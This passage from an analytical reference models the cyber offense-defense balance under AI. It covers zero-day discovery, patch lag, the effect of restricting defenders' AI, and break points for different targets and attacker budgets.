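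| Attacker's effort (flaws it could find) | Zero-days if the defender makes an equal effort | Zero-days if the defender makes half the effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 150 | 0 | 25 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

At low effort the restriction barely weakens the defender, because neither side has found many flaws and they rarely find the same one. It does the most harm at middling effort. A defender equal to the attacker faces at most 25 zero-days, while a restricted one faces up to 50, and both sides must invest twice as much before the danger disappears. In this model, restrictions make the dangerous period longer and worse but don't change who wins in the end.

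The result depends on defenders running out of flaws to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear, but they expect defence to win decisively only if defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones. They also assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. But if both sides use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which would favour the defender.

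*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) offers some evidence on whether flaws run out, based on how the rate of new discoveries falls over time. With simple automated testing, the rate falls so fast that the total is limited, so faster testing just finds the same flaws sooner. The rate falls more slowly for groups of human researchers, slowly enough that the supply may never end. Lohn and Jackson therefore welcome tools that are only faster, but worry about tools as inventive as people.

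Those measurements predate today's models, and the results from Project Glasswing are mixed. Mythos Preview found hundreds of flaws in Firefox but only a minor one in curl. Perhaps small, stable programs can run out of flaws while a browser that changes every month cannot. If so, the good outcome Garfinkel and Dafoe describe could come years earlier for some software than for the rest.

For some physical attacks, more investment on both sides may never favour the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe also consider missiles fired at a ship. Suppose that each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time and that every missile that gets through hits. With one interceptor per missile, an average of two missiles out of ten hit the ship, and 200 out of a thousand. More investment on both sides therefore makes things worse for the ship, unless the defender can fill the sky with interceptors, which Garfinkel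 and Dafoe doubt. They think defensive drones might be able to fill the sky against a swarm of attacking drones, because drones can hover and deal with several attackers in turn, but they are far from sure. So a police force facing a cartel's drones can't assume that more drones on both sides will eventually favour it.

### A model of patch lag

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it, but real defenders still have to write and install a patch. In the data Lohn and Jackson used, about 80% of flaws had a patch by the day they were disclosed, but after 100 days only about half of all machines had the patches for half of all flaws.

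The following model is this reference's own, and is only an illustration. An attacker finds r usable flaws a year in a target's systems, at random times and independently of each other. Each stays open for L years, the patch lag, so the average number open at any moment is rL. The chance that at least one is open when the attacker wants to strike is

1 − e^(−rL)

Suppose that restrictions on the defender's AI double the patch lag from 30 days to 60.

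| Usable flaws found per year | Chance of an open flaw, 30-day lag | Chance of an open flaw, 60-day lag | Cost of the restrictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 15% | 28% | 13 points |
| 8.4 | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 10 | 56% | 81% | 25 points |
| 20 | 81% | 96% | 16 points |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Almost none |

An attacker who finds two flaws a year usually has nothing to use, whatever the restrictions. One who finds a hundred always has something. Restrictions matter most in between. Their cost is e^(−rL) − e^(−2rL). If x stands for e^(−rL), this is x − x², which is largest when x is one half, so the peak comes where

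rL = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

With a lag of 30 days, that is 8.4 flaws a year.

This is the best argument for treating middle-tier adversaries as a separate problem, but which attackers count as middle-tier depends on the target. Doubling the patching delay does the most harm against an attacker who finds 36 flaws a year if the company normally patches within a week, and against one who finds 1.4 a year if it normally takes six months. Restrictions can therefore hurt a careful software company most when it faces a well-funded state, and a slow hospital most when it faces a fairly ordinary gang.

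Doubling the whole lag is probably too pessimistic for most organisations. If AI affects only five of the 30 days, and restrictions double those five, the lag rises to 35 days. With ten flaws a year, the chance of an open flaw then rises from 56% to 62%. Nobody has measured the real figure, either in the student contest or at Hugging Face. Lohn and Jackson's data suggest that installation takes most of the time, and a restricted AI can help with much of that.

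Because only the product rL matters, halving the number of flaws an attacker finds exactly offsets doubling the defender's lag. If the attacker has a stolen or open-weight model, a restriction slows the defender without reducing the number of flaws the attacker finds. Against criminals who rent commercial models, as several ransomware affiliates did, the same restriction could leave defenders better off.

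### What the model leaves out

The patch lag depends partly on attackers. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) measures a flaw's dangerous period as the time the defender takes to fix it minus the time attackers take to build an exploit. In Lohn and Jackson's data, about half of flaws had an exploit within 50 days, so a company that took 60 days to patch one of them was exposed for at least ten. If attackers need only four days, as in one case in 2026, the same company is exposed for 56. Faster exploits can therefore far more than double the dangerous period, even if the defender patches as quickly as before.

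The formula gives the chance that a flaw is open at one moment, but patient attackers, such as North Korean hackers, can wait for one. The chance that at least one flaw is open at some point in a year is 1 − e^(−r(1+L)). For an attacker who finds two flaws a year, doubling the lag raises this from about 89% to only 90%. Since the defender will very likely be vulnerable at some point, it needs ways to catch an intruder who has already got in.

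An attack on a phone often needs several flaws at once. If it needs three, and the attacker finds ten of each kind a year, the chance of having a complete chain rises from 18% with a 30-day lag to 53% with a 60-day lag. The restrictions then raise the attacker's chance by 35 percentage points, compared with 25 when one flaw is enough, and the attackers they help most are stronger than in the one-flaw case. Companies with many layers of protection may have more to lose from slow patching than the simple model suggests.

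Discoveries also tend to come in batches, for instance when a better AI model appears. If ten flaws a year arrive in two batches of five, the target is open only as often as it would be with two flaws a year, but attackers have five ways in each time.

The model treats r as fixed, although defenders can lower it by finding flaws first. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models discovery and patching together and finds that the number of exploits stays bounded only if attackers' growth is slower than both. Speeding up the faster of the two therefore helps little. In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up patching so much that discovery becomes the bottleneck, and the number of exploits then grows without limit. In Project Glasswing, repairs lagged behind discovery instead, which IAPS warns could put many connected systems at risk.

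Restrictions could make either problem worse, depending on whether they slow the search for flaws or the repairs. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) compares a case in which AI makes attackers and defenders four times as fast with one in which it helps only attackers. The number of openings grows substantially when AI helps only attackers. A restricted defender falls between the two cases because it still has AI, and the student and Hugging Face evidence puts it closer to the first.

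#### Other ways in

Stolen passwords and bribed employees don't depend on patches. If an attacker has a chance q of getting in by such a route, the total chance of a successful attack becomes

1 − (1 − q) × e^(−rL)

The harm from the restrictions shrinks by the same factor, 1 − q. If a company's passwords are so weak that q is 60%, taking twice as long to patch lowers its chance of holding out against an attacker who finds ten flaws a year by ten percentage points instead of 25. This is probably the main reason limits on AI mattered so little in the ransomware cases.

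AI can raise q as well. Lohn and Jackson modelled an attacker who sends deceptive emails to a company's staff and wants one person to click before anyone raises the alarm. The attacker succeeds 28% of the time with ordinary emails and 84% of the time with AI-written emails as convincing as a skilled person's. (Their formula gives 84% only if staff report 0.5% of the AI-written emails, not the 1.5% in their table.) If automatic filters improve enough to catch a quarter of the emails, success falls to 28%. Filtering email requires no dangerous abilities, so a restricted defender could do it as well as anyone.

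#### What happens after a break-in

The model counts successful attacks but doesn't measure the harm each one does, which depends partly on how far an intruder can spread. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems in which AI finds flaws eight times as fast as before. Faghani writes in the paper's summary that dividing a network into separate parts can limit the damage more than faster repairs do if the network has a few highly connected hubs, but the reported results for such a network suggest otherwise. Doubling the capacity for repairs left a risk score of 0.66, weakening the connections by 60% left 0.83, and doing both left 0.62. Faghani did not fit the simulation to any real company, so the numbers are less useful than the general point that the two measures work better together.

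A single release of an engineered pathogen, or the theft of a model that can design one, could do more harm than all the losses in the comparison table combined. Against such attacks, a fall from 28% to 15% is not enough, and the sum of many small losses is a poor measure of the danger. Byrnes's argument is much stronger here, because defenders may not get the chance to learn from a first failure. The best response may be a defence that doesn't depend on speed, like Buterin's air filters.

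### Break points for different targets

The model can still give a rough break point. Let H be the harm from one successful attack and T the largest expected loss the defender can accept. The defender can then tolerate a chance of T/H that a flaw is open when the attacker strikes. Setting this equal to 1 − e^(−rL) gives

r* = −ln(1 − T/H) / L

where r* is the number of usable flaws a year above which the defence is no longer good enough. If T is at least as large as H, the defender can afford to lose and there is no break point. The table gives r* for several defenders.

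| Chance the defender can tolerate | 7-day lag | 30-day lag | 60-day lag | 180-day lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 36 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 1.3 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Doubling the lag halves the break point. This matters only if a real attacker falls between the old value and the new one. A company that patches in 30 days and can tolerate a 10% risk holds against an attacker who finds one flaw a year. If restrictions double its lag to 60 days, it no longer holds. Against an attacker who finds 20 flaws a year, it fails with either lag.

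RAND's illustrative price of $500,000 for a browser exploit allows a very rough conversion of these figures into attacker budgets. An attacker that spent a whole OC3 budget of $1 million on exploits each year would get two, and one that spent an OC4 budget of $10 million would get 20. For the company with a 30-day lag and a 10% tolerance, the break point is then below OC3. It moves to between OC3 and OC4 if the company either cuts its lag to seven days or raises its tolerance to 50%. A cryptocurrency exchange with a 1% tolerance would fail against either attacker even with a seven-day lag.

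The guess that defenders start to fail between OC3 and OC4 is therefore reasonable for careful organisations with moderate losses at stake, but not as a general rule. Prices are also poor estimates of r. The criminals who used Coruna got exploits they could never have afforded to develop, and a thousand AI agents running on a stolen model might find flaws for far less than any broker charges.

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance* makes a similar point about war. It defines the balance as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's, and argues that every conflict and every objective has its own balance. In its example, an invader must spend three times as much as the defender to seize half of a mountainous country, but only an equal amount to seize all of it, because the defenders are too few to hold the whole territory. Strengthening one defence can also weaken another. In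 computer security, a published patch can raise the break point of an organisation that installs it and lower that of a neighbour that doesn't.

The model fits Coruna and the hijacked Metabase servers best, because in both cases the outcome depended largely on whether the victim had installed an existing patch. It fits the NSO case less well, because most of the lag that mattered to the victims had probably passed before WhatsApp knew about the flaw.

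The model fits the North Korean thefts badly, because they relied mainly on deceiving people. The delays that mattered were the two days the altered web page stayed online before the Bybit theft and the roughly 20 minutes in which most of the Binance money left. A version of the model could measure the time until someone detects and stops an intruder, instead of the time until a patch. Requiring human approval might then double a ten-minute lag. That would matter a great deal at an exchange, but hardly at all at an organisation where intruders need weeks to find anything valuable.

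A break point based on software flaws doesn't apply to cartels and scam syndicates, which rely on corrupt officials who warn compounds about raids and lonely people who trust strangers. Their break point would have to depend on how many officials they can bribe, how many witnesses they can frighten and how quickly banks stop suspicious payments. Nobody has published the figures needed to estimate it.
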